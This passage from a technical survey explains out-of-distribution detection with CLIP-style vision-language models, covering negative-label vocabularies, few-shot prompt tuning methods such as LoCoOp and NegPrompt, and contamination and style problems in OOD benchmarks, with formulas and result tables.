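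The score adds up the exponentials of the image's similarities to all the known labels, so it doesn't matter if CLIP confuses one known class with another. In one example, a husky in a shark costume gets the label "great white shark", which is wrong but still a known class. Summing matters most for images that CLIP classifies badly. With ImageNet-A as the familiar images, MCM's average AUROC was 72.16% and NegLabel's was 87.94%. On ordinary ImageNet images, using only the best-matching known label in the numerator made little difference.

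### Splitting the negative labels into groups

With 10,000 negative labels, some will match a familiar image by accident. NegLabel reduces the effect of these matches by dividing the labels into 100 groups of 100, computing the score with each group separately, and averaging the 100 scores. Suppose one negative label has the same cosine as "dog" for a picture of a dog, and the others match poorly enough to ignore. A single score computed with all the labels would drop to about 0.5, but with groups only one of the 100 scores drops that far, and the average is about 0.995.

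The same arithmetic hurts detection when an unfamiliar image resembles a known class and closely matches only one negative label. With "wolf" on the list, grouping would raise the wolf's score from 0.05 to about 0.99 if the other 99 groups contained nothing similar. Grouping therefore helps only if unfamiliar images match many negative labels. Images in the four OOD collections seem to do so, since grouping lowered average FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40%.

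### Do more negative labels always help?

Jiang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for using many negative labels. It simplifies the detector to a count. A label matches an image if their cosine exceeds some threshold, and the detector rejects images with too many matches. Each negative label matches a familiar image with probability p₁ and an unfamiliar one with a higher probability p₂. If the matches of M labels are independent, the count has

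mean M·p and standard deviation √( M·p·(1 − p) ).

The gap between the two means grows in proportion to M, while the standard deviations grow only with √M, so the two distributions of counts overlap less as M increases. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, for example, the normal approximation gives an FPR95 of 14% for 1,000 labels and about one in a billion for 10,000.

Real matches aren't independent. A picture that matches "meadow" will probably match "pasture" too, and a cluttered street matches more words than a close-up of a coin. If the matches of two labels have an average correlation of ρ across images, the standard deviation becomes

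√( M·p·(1 − p)·(1 + (M − 1)·ρ) ).

For large M, this also grows in proportion to M, so the separation between familiar and unfamiliar images levels off. With ρ = 0.01, 10,000 labels separate the images only as well as 99 independent ones, and no number of labels can do better than 100 independent ones.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that new labels may overlap in meaning with earlier ones and that performance can't improve without limit. An appendix extends the argument to labels with different match probabilities, but still treats the matches as independent. Their experiments show a large gap between the simple model and reality, since scoring by the count itself, with 10,000 labels and a cosine threshold of 0.25, gave an AUROC of only 78.12%. They also varied the number of labels in the full method and compared their selection with words drawn at random from WordNet. The table gives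 average FPR95 on ImageNet.

| Negative labels | Selected for distance | Drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.24% | 45.00% |
| 1,000 | 36.14% | 35.69% |
| 2,000 | 30.42% | 34.99% |
| 5,000 | 26.63% | 34.67% |
| 10,000 | 25.40% | 34.69% |
| 20,000 | 26.56% | 34.23% |
| 50,000 | 31.67% | 34.03% |

The random words are the better test of the argument, because adding more doesn't change the kind of words used. Increasing their number from 1,000 to 50,000 improved FPR95 by less than two points. Gains would level off like this if the matches were correlated.

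The other column also reflects the order in which the words were selected. The 100 most distant words are useless, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that they are far from every image, familiar or not. Beyond 10,000, the added words are closer to the known labels and match more of the familiar images. Distance from the known labels therefore helps only up to a point, and the best number of words probably depends on the label list.

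### Classes proposed by a language model

WordNet words are chosen for being unlike the known labels, so they're unlikely to include "wolf" when "dog" is known. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead ask a language model for classes that look similar to the known ones. Their method, EOE, has three prompts:

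- For far-OOD images, the model summarizes the known labels as broad categories, then lists classes that look like those categories but are unrelated to them.
- For near-OOD images, it lists visually similar classes for each known label, such as things that resemble a horse.
- For fine-grained tasks, such as telling known bird species from unknown ones, it lists other species that aren't in the dataset.

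EOE applies a softmax with τ = 1 to the known and proposed labels together. The score is the highest known probability minus 0.25 times the highest proposed one. At this temperature, the score ranks images by approximately

c_known − 0.25·c_proposed − 0.75·c̄,

where the first two terms are the highest cosines on each list and c̄ is the average over both. Because the best proposed label has its own term, a single good match counts even at τ = 1, where it would disappear in a sum.

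When the known classes were birds, cars, foods or pets, EOE's average FPR95 on far-OOD images was 0.21%, against 2.68% for MCM. These tests leave little room for improvement, since the highest cosine alone gave 0.69%. On ImageNet, which is harder, Cao and colleagues report an FPR95 12.68 points lower than MCM's.

*NegAS* (2026) applies the idea to object detectors, which both locate and name objects in an image. It also asks a language model for candidate labels, then compares each with every known label using the cosine similarity of their text embeddings.

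### Neutral phrases as reference points

A negative label doesn't have to name anything specific. *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports that pictures without a matching label tend to have a high cosine similarity with long, vague sentences, while a picture of a cat still matches "cat" best. The paper's method, CMA, adds as many neutral phrases as there are known labels and otherwise computes the MCM score, with τ = 1. The phrases appear in the denominator but can't be the winning label.

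This changes the average that MCM in effect subtracts from the highest cosine. With equal numbers of known labels and phrases, CMA ranks images by approximately

c_max − ½·(average over known labels + average over phrases).

The phrases therefore measure how strongly an image matches text in general, and the score subtracts part of that general match. Lee and colleagues found little benefit from adding more phrases than labels because extra phrases only shift the weights between the two averages.

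On ImageNet, CMA had an average AUROC of 93.05% and an FPR95 of 32.79%, compared with 90.76% and 42.82% for MCM. But the choice of phrase changed average FPR95 by up to 19.95 points, about twice CMA's improvement over MCM. Without unfamiliar images to test on, a user has no reliable way to find a good phrase.

### Vocabularies that adapt to the test images

A fixed set of negative labels can fail to cover the unfamiliar images that appear during testing. Yabin Zhang and Lei Zhang's AdaNeg (2024) introduced adaptive negative proxies, which are vectors that replace the fixed labels and change during testing. *ANTS* (2025) uses a multimodal language model to adapt the negative text at test time. Other work trains the negative labels beforehand, as *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) does with a small set of prompts.

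*Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CoEvo, a method that adapts text and visual proxies together and keeps a separate cache for each. CoEvo uses test images to guide its search for new negative words, refines the visual proxies as it goes, and adjusts the weight of each cache in the final score.

The modality gap makes some adjustment of this kind necessary. If a detector put a stored picture into the same sum as text labels at scale 100, the picture would outweigh them all, even if it were unrelated to the test image.

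Tang and colleagues report that CoEvo improves AUROC on ImageNet by 1.33% and reduces FPR95 by 45.98% compared with strong negative-label methods. The second figure must be a relative reduction, since NegLabel's FPR95 was only 25.40%. A reduction of that size would lower it to about 13.7%, slightly below the result with the true names. This is possible because stored test images can contain information that class names don't.

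As with Hu and colleagues' prototypes, one mistake can affect later scores. If the detector stores a badly lit dog as a negative proxy, later pictures of dogs in poor light will score lower and may be stored as well. A stream with almost no unfamiliar images gives the detector little to learn from and many chances to make such mistakes. The scores also drift as the proxies change, so a threshold set at the start to accept 95% of familiar images may no longer do so. Benchmarks that mix large numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images favour adaptive methods, so users should test such a method on a stream with the mix they expect.

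### Familiar images that match a negative label

Negative labels close to the known classes help most with near-OOD images but are also the most likely to cause false rejections. Suppose a photograph of a husky has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with "dog", a known class, and 0.27 with "wolf", a negative label. Adding "wolf" lowers the photograph's score from almost 1 to 0.74. If nearly all other images of known classes score above 0.99, a threshold that accepts 95% of them will reject the husky.

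FPR95 partly hides this problem because it is measured at a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar images, whichever classes they come from. A detector could have an excellent FPR95 and still reject most images of one class. The published averages don't show whether this happens, so a user who cares about every class would need to check the acceptance rate for each one.

EOE and NegLabel can both miss words that mean the same as a known label. EOE compares strings, which removes an exact duplicate of "dog" but leaves "hound". NegLabel compares embeddings, but it ignores the closest 5% of known labels, so a synonym can pass if it resembles only a few of them. When Jiang and colleagues used the closest label instead, average FPR95 rose slightly, from 25.40% to 26.81%. Such synonyms therefore seem to do little harm on average, though they could still matter for the classes they describe.

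### Choosing a vocabulary with the test in mind

A large vocabulary may contain the names of the classes used as OOD images, which makes the test look less like detecting unknown classes. Jiang and colleagues respond that the test is fair if the vocabulary is large enough, just as researchers accept zero-shot tests of models that may have seen similar images in training. They add that developers who know which unfamiliar classes to expect can deliberately include those names.

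The response is convincing for a general dictionary. Drawing 50,000 WordNet words at random gave an FPR95 of 34.03%, well below MCM's 43.93%, and nobody chose those words to suit the test. The response is less convincing for smaller, handpicked vocabularies. *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2024) builds extra negative labels from 14 broad words, including "scene", "place", "landscape" and "pattern". The paper argues that these words cover nearly all real-world objects, but they also describe the SUN, Places and Textures collections very well. Lee and colleagues similarly found that the phrase "a large photo of the scene we live in" did poorly on average but did best on SUN. They present this as both a limitation and an opportunity to tailor phrases to a setting.

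EOE gives the language model only the known labels, but the user still has to choose between the far-OOD, near-OOD and fine-grained prompts, which requires some idea of what the unfamiliar images will be.

The choice of vocabulary matters. When Jiang and colleagues selected 10,000 titles from the English Wikipedia instead of WordNet words, FPR95 rose to 47.78%, worse than MCM with no negative labels. On Textures, it was 86.68%. Many Wikipedia titles name particular people, places and works, so they are poor descriptions of texture images such as a close-up of fabric.

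Settings can also be fitted to a benchmark. With the template "The nice {label}.", NegLabel's FPR95 was 18.5 points lower than MCM's. With the ordinary template "A photo of a {label}.", it was 36.78%, which removes more than half of that advantage. Jiang and colleagues compared the templates on the same four OOD collections that they used for their main results, so on a new task the improvement from adding WordNet words may be closer to 7 points than to 18.5.

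## Learning prompts for detection from a few images

A list of negative words may not cover what a user's unfamiliar images show. Labelled photographs of the known classes can also supply negatives, because a photograph of a dog usually shows grass, a sofa or somebody's legs as well. Few-shot detectors learn from 1 to 16 labelled images per known class, or 1,000 to 16,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and no OOD images. Training changes only the prompt vectors, as in CoOp, and the encoders stay frozen.

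### Why a prompt trained to classify may detect badly

CoOp's loss compares the known labels only with one another, so it never penalizes a high score for an image that fits none of them. *LoCoOp* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also points out that training that pulls the text embedding of "dog" towards a photograph of a dog pulls it towards the lawn behind the dog as well. A photograph of an empty lawn may then score too high for "dog".

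With one image per class, CoOp detected OOD images worse than untuned CLIP, with an average FPR95 of 44.81% against 42.82% for zero-shot MCM. Its accuracy also fell, from 67.0% to 66.2%, so one image per class may be too few to train on. With 16 images per class, CoOp's FPR95 was 36.83%, clearly better than without tuning.

### Background patches as unfamiliar images

LoCoOp keeps CoOp's loss and adds a term that uses the background of each training image:

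1. Compute label probabilities for each of the image's 196 patches, as GL-MCM does.
2. Find the rank of the image's true label in each patch.
3. Treat a patch as background if the true label isn't among the top K predictions.
4. Raise the entropy of the predictions for the background patches.

The full loss for an image x with label y is

L = −log p(y | x) − λ·H(pⱼ),

where pⱼ stands for the label probabilities of a background patch j, H is the entropy, and λ is 0.25.

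Suppose a patch of grass has a cosine of 0.22 with "dog" and 0.19 with both "cat" and "horse". At scale 100, "dog" gets a probability of 0.91. The entropy term changes the prompt to move each of the three probabilities towards one third. Equal probabilities require only equal cosines, which could all be high, although Miyai and colleagues describe the term as making the patch dissimilar to every label. Equal cosines are still enough to give a low MCM score.

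Miyai and colleagues set K to 200 for ImageNet. A small K would be risky because ImageNet has many similar classes, and a patch that shows a dog's ear may match dozens of other breeds better than the right one. At K = 0, LoCoOp treats every patch as background, and detection gets worse. At K = 1,000, no patch counts as background, so LoCoOp is the same as CoOp. Results changed little between 200 and 900, and even K = 980, which selects about one patch per image, clearly beat CoOp. K has to be smaller when there are fewer labels, since a task with 100 labels would have no background patches at K = 200.

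The table gives FPR95 for CLIP-B/16 with ImageNet's labels, averaged over the four usual OOD collections. Two columns use the MCM score, and the other two add GL-MCM's patch score to it with equal weight.

| Images per class | CoOp, MCM | LoCoOp, MCM | CoOp, with patches | LoCoOp, with patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tuning) | 42.82% | 42.82% | 35.47% | 35.47% |
| 1 | 44.81% | 40.17% | 36.58% | 33.52% |
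| 2 | 41.85% | 38.89% | 36.91% | 32.30% |
| 4 | 40.39% | 36.95% | 33.82% | 29.61% |
| 8 | 38.52% | 36.00% | 31.80% | 28.20% |
| 16 | 36.83% | 33.98% | 30.67% | 28.66% |

LoCoOp beats CoOp in every row that involves training. But much of its lead over zero-shot MCM comes from the patch score, which needs no training. With one image per class, LoCoOp's best FPR95 is 9.3 points below that of zero-shot MCM but only 2 points below that of zero-shot GL-MCM. More images help up to about eight per class. LoCoOp takes 1.4 times as long to train as CoOp, but training CoOp for longer didn't improve its results, so the extra time doesn't explain LoCoOp's lead over CoOp.

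LoCoOp depends on identifying the background correctly. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that it often treats parts of the object as background, especially in images that the model classifies with low confidence. When they split the training images into two groups by confidence, LoCoOp was much worse at out-of-distribution detection after training on the low-confidence group. These images may also be worse for training in other ways, so errors in identifying the background may not explain the whole difference.

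Their method, SCT, weights the two parts of the loss by p, the probability of the correct label:

L = −(1 − p)·log p − λ·p·H(pⱼ).

If p is 0.95, the background term keeps 95% of its weight and the classification term keeps 5%, while if p is 0.3, they keep 30% and 70%. Reducing the classification term's weight as p rises should also slow the growth in confidence that cross-entropy causes once the model classifies its training images correctly. Yu and colleagues report a 3% improvement in FPR95 over the previous best method on ImageNet.

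### Crops that resemble the known classes

For a dog classifier, an empty lawn is easier to detect as OOD than a wolf, which looks like a dog. In *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) therefore look for negatives that share features with the known classes. They take 256 random crops of each training image and compare each crop with the text for its class. They use the 32 most similar crops as images of the class and the 32 least similar as OOD images.

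Training then fits one prompt per known class and 100 OOD prompts that contain no class name. The detection score is the share of similarity that falls on the known prompts, as with negative labels. The loss has three parts:

- cross-entropy on the crops that represent a class, with the OOD prompts included in the softmax
- 0.3 times the average logarithm of the detection score on the OOD crops, which training lowers
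- 0.2 times the average cosine between OOD prompts, which keeps them from becoming copies of one another.

The choice of negatives had a large effect on detection. In one comparison, prompts trained with negatives cropped from four images per class had an average FPR95 of 16.38%, compared with 61.83% when the negatives were photographs of birds and 57.15% when they were random noise.

In their main test, with ImageNet's 1,000 labels and four images per class, Bai and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 26.08% for ID-like prompts, 12 points below LoCoOp. But they scored LoCoOp without patches and left SUN out of the average. Including SUN raises the average for ID-like prompts to 30.07%, while LoCoOp with patches reached 29.61%. With one image per class, ID-like prompts still do slightly better, at 31.78% against LoCoOp's 33.52%.

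Bai and colleagues attribute their weak result on SUN partly to its labels, since 145 of 400 randomly chosen SUN images showed an ImageNet class. A detector that recognizes the known class in such an image is marked wrong. But these labeling errors can't easily explain why LoCoOp did better on the same collection. Bai and colleagues also suggest that random crops often contain textures, plants and animals, which would help on iNaturalist and Textures but not on the scenes in SUN and Places.

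### Learning what "not a dog" looks like

*Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces NegPrompt, which learns negative prompts without using crops or patches. It first trains an ordinary CoOp prompt and freezes it, then trains two negative prompts that act like a phrase such as "a photo of not a dog". Both are templates that accept any class name, so every class uses the same two. The detector computes the MCM score with the negative prompts added to the denominator.

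Three terms shape the negative prompts:

1. Each training image should match all the negative prompts equally well. The one for "dog" contains the word "dog", but it mustn't match a picture of a dog better than the one for "cat" does.
2. Each negative prompt should stay close to the ordinary prompt of its class (weight 0.1). Otherwise it could end up far from every image, like the most distant WordNet words in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.
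3. The two negative prompts of a class should differ from each other (weight 0.05).

The order of training is essential. Training the ordinary and negative prompts together raised FPR95 to 90.07% and lowered accuracy to 62.8%.

With 16 images per class, NegPrompt reached an average AUROC of 94.81% and an FPR95 of 23.01%, compared with 93.52% and 28.66% for LoCoOp. Some of this lead may come from the encoder, because NegPrompt used OpenCLIP's weights, while the LoCoOp figures come from a model with OpenAI's weights. The paper also reports an FPR95 about 28 points lower than CoOp's, based on an average of 51.68% for CoOp. However, CoOp's four separate results average 38.9%, so the difference is actually about 16 points.

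NegPrompt can also transfer to classes without training images. When trained on 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested with all 1,000 labels, it had an FPR95 of 25.86%, compared with 37.09% for LoCoOp trained on the same 100 classes. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) combines OOD prompts that have fixed labels with others whose labels are also learned.

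### Comparing an image with typical members of a class

Zihan Zhang and colleagues proposed dual-pattern matching (DPM) in 2024. It compares a test image with text and also with statistics from labelled images. Naiknaware and Sekeh (2026), in *T-QPM*, build on it with a score whose image part works as follows. For each class k, average the label probabilities over its labelled images to get a typical pattern μₖ. Then compare the test image's probabilities p with the closest pattern:

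score = highest logit − β · minₖ Σⱼ pⱼ·log(pⱼ / μₖⱼ).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two patterns are the same, and β sets its weight. Suppose pictures of dogs get average probabilities of 0.90 for "dog", 0.08 for "cat" and 0.02 for "horse". An image with 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09 has the same confidence for "dog", but its divergence from the dog pattern is 0.11 because pictures of dogs seldom get a higher probability for "horse" than for "cat". A version called DPM-T also trains prompts and projection layers.

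### Few-shot and zero-shot methods on harder images

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) compares five zero-shot and four few-shot methods. Besides the usual OOD images, it uses ImageNet classes closely related to the known ones, wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and satellite images. The few-shot methods trained on 16 images per class from the domain being tested, except ID-like prompts, which used one per class because they take longer to train. The table gives AUROC for seven of the methods.

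| Method | Usual OOD images | Related ImageNet classes | Wildlife | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM (zero-shot) | 90.52% | 74.32% | 76.42% | 52.80% |
| GL-MCM (zero-shot) | 92.08% | 75.36% | 72.46% | 52.85% |
| NegLabel (zero-shot) | 94.83% | 72.15% | 78.74% | 53.73% |
| CoOp | 92.38% | 76.63% | 71.35% | 56.44% |
| LoCoOp | 93.49% | 73.74% | 65.50% | 55.99% |
| NegPrompt | 92.73% | 80.95% | 57.62% | 56.33% |
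| ID-like prompts | 90.35% | 67.42% | 60.18% | 51.37% |

No method did best on every test. NegPrompt led on related classes but came last on wildlife, while NegLabel led on wildlife and on the usual images. LoCoOp, which learns to ignore backgrounds, did worse than untuned CLIP on related classes, possibly because ignoring the background doesn't help to tell a known dog breed from an unknown one when both appear on the same lawns.

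The wildlife results show most clearly that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection. LoCoOp's training raised accuracy from 7.6% to 45.4%, but its AUROC was 7 points lower than that of GL-MCM, which uses the same kind of score without training. Noda and colleagues suggest that training hinders the detection of subtle differences between species. Another possible reason is that the OOD images included frames with no animal, which untuned CLIP may recognize even though it is poor at identifying species.

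On satellite images, tuning raised accuracy from 20% to as much as 39%, but no method's AUROC exceeded 57%, so detection was still only slightly better than guessing.

Noda and colleagues also tested transfer to other image styles by adding drawings, damaged images and newly collected photographs to the test with related classes. They conclude that few-shot methods lose more performance than zero-shot ones because few-shot methods adapt to the style of their training images. The evidence for this special weakness is slight, because few-shot methods lost an average of 5.9 points of AUROC and zero-shot methods 5.3, and CLIPN, a zero-shot method, had the largest single loss.

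### Known classes that change over time

Cars, phones and clothes look different after a few years, even if their labels stay the same. T-QPM extends dual-pattern matching to handle such changes. It recomputes the typical patterns for each period and adjusts two weights in the score, while the encoders and the threshold stay fixed. The method assumes that the list of known classes never changes, that someone labels new images in every period, and that each test image comes with a caption.

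T-QPM lowers an image's score when its caption matches a known label, because an OOD image may have a caption that mentions a known class. But this also lowers the score of an image that does show a known class, such as a photograph of a dog accurately captioned "a dog on a beach". The OOD images came from captioned collections, so differences in how people wrote the captions could have influenced the results.

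Naiknaware and Sekeh tested T-QPM on CLEAR100, a set of photographs divided into ten periods, with COCO images as the out-of-distribution data. T-QPM's FPR95 was 17.42% in the second period and 20.51% in the eighth, compared with 41.53% and 46.73% for DPM.

The published figures contain patterns that separate experiments are unlikely to produce. On CLEAR100, FPR95 rises between the two periods by exactly 8.2 points for MCM and 6.0 for LoCoOp on all five OOD collections. On Core50, a dataset of household objects, switching from the B/16 to the B/32 encoder multiplies T-QPM's FPR95 by 1.10 in the early period and 1.12 in the late one for every collection. The paper's sensitivity tests also give 10.28% for a setting that has 17.42% in the main results. The experiments would need to be repeated before these numbers could support the method.

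Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, allow the labels to change too. Their model meets a sequence of environments, each with its own images and label list, and scores an image by

maxᵢ ( pᵢ + A·qᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the softmax probability of label i in the current list and qᵢ that of label i in the previous one. A measures how similar the two environments' embeddings are, and becomes negative if the similarity is below a threshold. The formula adds the first label of one list to the first label of the other, and so on, so the lists must have equal length and their order affects the result.

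Sekeh and Wisell prove that this score accepts no more OOD images than MCM does at an adjusted threshold. The proof assumes that an OOD image's exponentiated similarities sum to at least as much over the old labels as over the new ones, and that the image's best match stands out by no more than a limited amount. Because the two thresholds differ, the theorem doesn't show that FPR95 improves.

They also bound AUROC for a detector that uses the highest cosine. If this cosine is on average η higher for ID images than for OOD images, and ν is the sum of its variances in the two groups, then

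AUROC ≥ η² / (η² + ν).

With η = 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03 in each group, the AUROC is guaranteed to be at least 58%. If the cosines were normally distributed, it would be 88%, so the bound is loose.

When a detector keeps adding each environment's labels to a single list, an image's highest cosine similarity to any label can only rise. At a fixed threshold, the detector therefore accepts more and more images from earlier environments. These images count as ID because their labels are on the list, so accepting them is an error only if the user now wants to reject them.

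### Accuracy, detection and the cost of labels

The table compares accuracy and average FPR95 on ImageNet. The GL-MCM, CoOp, LoCoOp and NPOS figures include the patch score. NPOS fine-tunes CLIP on the full training set and creates artificial outliers.

| Method | Labelled images | Accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GL-MCM, no tuning | 0 | 67.0% | 35.5% |
| LoCoOp | 1,000 | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| LoCoOp | 16,000 | 71.7% | 28.7% |
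| CoOp | 16,000 | 72.1% | 30.7% |
| NegPrompt | 1,600 | 71.9% | 25.9% |
| NegPrompt | 16,000 | 72.1% | 23.0% |
| NPOS | about 1 million | 79.4% | 36.9% |

With 16 images per class, LoCoOp is 0.4 points less accurate than CoOp. Miyai and colleagues suspect that grass in the background helps to identify dogs, so a prompt that ignores it loses useful information. NegPrompt avoids this drop in accuracy because it still classifies images with the frozen CoOp prompt. NPOS has by far the highest accuracy, but it detects OOD images slightly worse than GL-MCM, which needs no training.

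Labelled images are hard to justify for detection alone on this benchmark, since NegLabel reached an FPR95 of 25.4% without any. The five-point gain in accuracy is a better reason to collect them. They can also be used to fit a temperature and set the threshold, but not if the prompt was trained on them, because their scores will tend to be too high. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training images could reject far more than 5% of new images of the same classes, so a user with 16 images per class might train on 12 and keep four for fitting the temperature and setting the threshold.

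## Images close to the known classes, and flawed benchmarks

NegLabel's average FPR95 of 25.4% comes from tests with images of plants, scenes and textures. A wildlife camera is more likely to photograph a species outside the known classes that resembles one of them. The usual test sets are a poor measure of performance on such images because they contain few close relatives of the known classes and differ from ImageNet in style and source as well as content. Some also include many photographs of known classes.

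### Why close relatives pass

Suppose photographs of dogs have an average cosine of 0.28 with "dog", with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the cosines follow a bell curve, the threshold that accepts 95% of the dogs is 0.247. Trees with an average of 0.20 and the same spread pass about 1% of the time. Wolves with an average of 0.26 pass 74% of the time. In general, if the two averages lie d standard deviations apart,

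FPR95 = Φ(1.645 − d) and AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. At d = 1 the AUROC is 76%, which sounds usable, but the FPR95 is 74%. It takes a d of 3 to bring the FPR95 down to 9%.

Wolves match "dog" well because the word describes what the two animals have in common. The softmax doesn't help much, since a wolf also resembles "dog" more than "cat" or "horse". At a fixed scale, the probabilities depend on an image embedding x only through the differences

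x·tᵢ − x·tⱼ = x·(tᵢ − tⱼ),

where tᵢ and tⱼ are label embeddings. Three labels give only two independent directions among the 512 of CLIP-B/16. Whatever separates wolves from dogs in the other 510 has no effect on the probabilities. Adding the negative label "wolf" brings in the direction in which "wolf" differs from "dog". With 1,000 labels the directions can cover the whole space, but a score such as the highest probability still reduces them to one number.

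### Known classes among the "unfamiliar" images

In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein (2023) checked 400 images from each of 11 collections that researchers use as OOD images for ImageNet, and removed those with an ImageNet object. In some collections, more than half of the images showed an ImageNet class. Rozumnyi and colleagues later measured how much this cleaning matters for EVA02-L, an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, using the best of 21 detection scores for each collection.

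| Collection | Share of the sample removed | FPR95, full collection | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 8% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Textures | 28% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| SSB-hard | 48% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species | 57% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Places | 62% | 25.3% | 9.2% |

Even a perfect detector would score badly on the full Places collection. If 62% of the images show a known class and the detector accepts 95% of those, as it should, its measured FPR95 is 59%. Judging by the figures in the table, EVA02-L accepted only about 35% of the contaminated images, presumably because the known object is often small or in the background. A detector that misses such objects scores better on Places than one that finds them. Contamination probably also explains why a quarter of the Places images were accepted in Jiang and colleagues' test, even with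 the true scene names as negative labels.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test set, NINCO, from 5,879 images that they inspected individually. EVA02-L has an FPR95 of 16.9% on it. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight image-text models, which did much worse. With the highest softmax probability as the score, their FPR95 averaged 60.9% on NINCO and 41.8% on the iNaturalist plants.

### Separating meaning from style

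If all the known images come from one source and all the OOD images from another, a detector may also succeed by picking up differences in lighting, framing or image quality rather than what the images show. Semantic shift is a change in what an image shows, while covariate shift is a change in how it looks, such as when a known object appears as a sketch.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to keep the style constant. They took their OOD images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and narrowed it down as follows:

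1. Remove the 1,000 known classes and every class above or below them in WordNet. "Frozen dessert" goes, for example, because it includes ice cream.
2. Remove all organisms, because WordNet's categories for them are inconsistent. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet doesn't link the two.
3. Remove classes that belong to a broad category which the known classes already represent. If the only known classes were "dog" and "vehicle", a classifier might really have learned "animal" and "vehicle", and it would be unclear whether a cat is OOD.
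4. Choose by hand the remaining classes that people can tell apart from the known ones. "Viola" goes because it looks like "violin", and "aqualung" because nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver.

The manual selection took 20 hours, and a further 6 hours went into removing mislabelled images. The result is 31,807 images from 637 classes.

Yang and colleagues then compared nine detection scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. With OOD images from OpenImage-O, ASH-B had an AUROC of 90.1%, against 84.6% for the highest softmax probability. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B had 79.5% and the highest softmax probability had 79.8%, and no score beat the latter by as much as one percentage point. The two test sets differ in their classes as well as their style, so style may not explain the whole change.

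Two further experiments give more direct evidence about style. When the known images were sketches of ImageNet classes and the OOD images were ordinary photographs of new classes, every score had an AUROC below 50%, meaning that sketches of known objects tended to score as less familiar than photographs of unknown ones. The other experiment used networks with random weights, which have learned no classes and so should have an AUROC of about 50%. Their AUROC was near 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but their scores tended to mark blurred photographs as OOD and noisy ones as familiar.

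None of these networks was an image-text model. CLIP was trained on far more styles, so it may be less sensitive to style, but Noda and colleagues found that CLIP-based detectors also lose accuracy when styles vary. They mixed styles in both the known and the unknown classes, so a detector couldn't use style to tell them apart. The nine methods ranked almost the same with and without the extra styles (rank correlation 0.90).

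### Distance as a matter of degree

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the choice of OOD images to the sorites paradox, in which removing a single grain of sand never turns a heap into something else. They sorted about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of distance from ImageNet in meaning and eight in style.

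To measure the two distances, they trained a rotation of CLIP's embedding space on sentences that combine object names with descriptions of style. The rotation is meant to make a change of name affect mainly the first half of the embedding, and a change of style mainly the second half. They then applied the rotation to images. The separation works fairly well. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 67.5% with the first half alone, 7.3% with the second half alone, and 70.1% with the full embedding.

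For most of the eight detection scores tested on a ResNet-50, AUROC was nearly 40 points higher at the largest distance in meaning than at the smallest. Style had a smaller effect. For the highest softmax probability, AUROC rose by 5.6 points per level of meaning and fell by 2.0 points per level of style.

This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, but they changed the style of the known images, while Long and colleagues changed only the style of the OOD images, and ImageNet-21K has few unusual styles. When Long and colleagues generated images in 51 styles, including stained glass and papercut, style affected the Mahalanobis score slightly more than meaning did, at 2.9 points per level against 2.7. Levels of style and meaning have no common unit, so neither study can establish which matters more in general.

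The graded test would be partly circular for CLIP detectors because CLIP's own embeddings determine which images count as close. Those images would be hard for CLIP almost by construction. An image's distance from the known classes also doesn't show whether a user would want it rejected.

### Where a class ends

Whether an unlisted dog breed is OOD depends on the other labels. A later paper from the same group, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2026), shows this with a ResNet-50 trained in two ways. One version learned 100 dog breeds as separate classes. The other learned the same breeds as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. Both were then tested on detecting 26 new breeds. With the merged class, AUROC was between 50% and 53% for all 15 detection methods. With separate breeds, most methods exceeded 70%, and the best reached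 76.5%.

Training the merged classifier doesn't require it to distinguish between breeds, because breed never affects the correct answer. CLIP's image encoder doesn't depend on the user's labels, so its embedding may still contain differences between breeds. But if the user's list has only "dog", "cat" and "horse", the detection score makes little use of those differences.

Benchmark designers draw the boundary between known classes and OOD images in different places. Yang and colleagues exclude all organisms and treat a viola as too close to a violin for a fair test. Noda and colleagues count a Great Pyrenees as OOD when the Dalmatian is a known class. Rozumnyi and colleagues include a diesel locomotive that ImageNet's labellers had called an electric one. Each choice suits some users, but you can't tell from the label alone which one a user wants. An instrument dealer would want the viola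 rejected, whereas someone sorting concert photographs would probably want it filed under "violin".

### Splitting ImageNet in two

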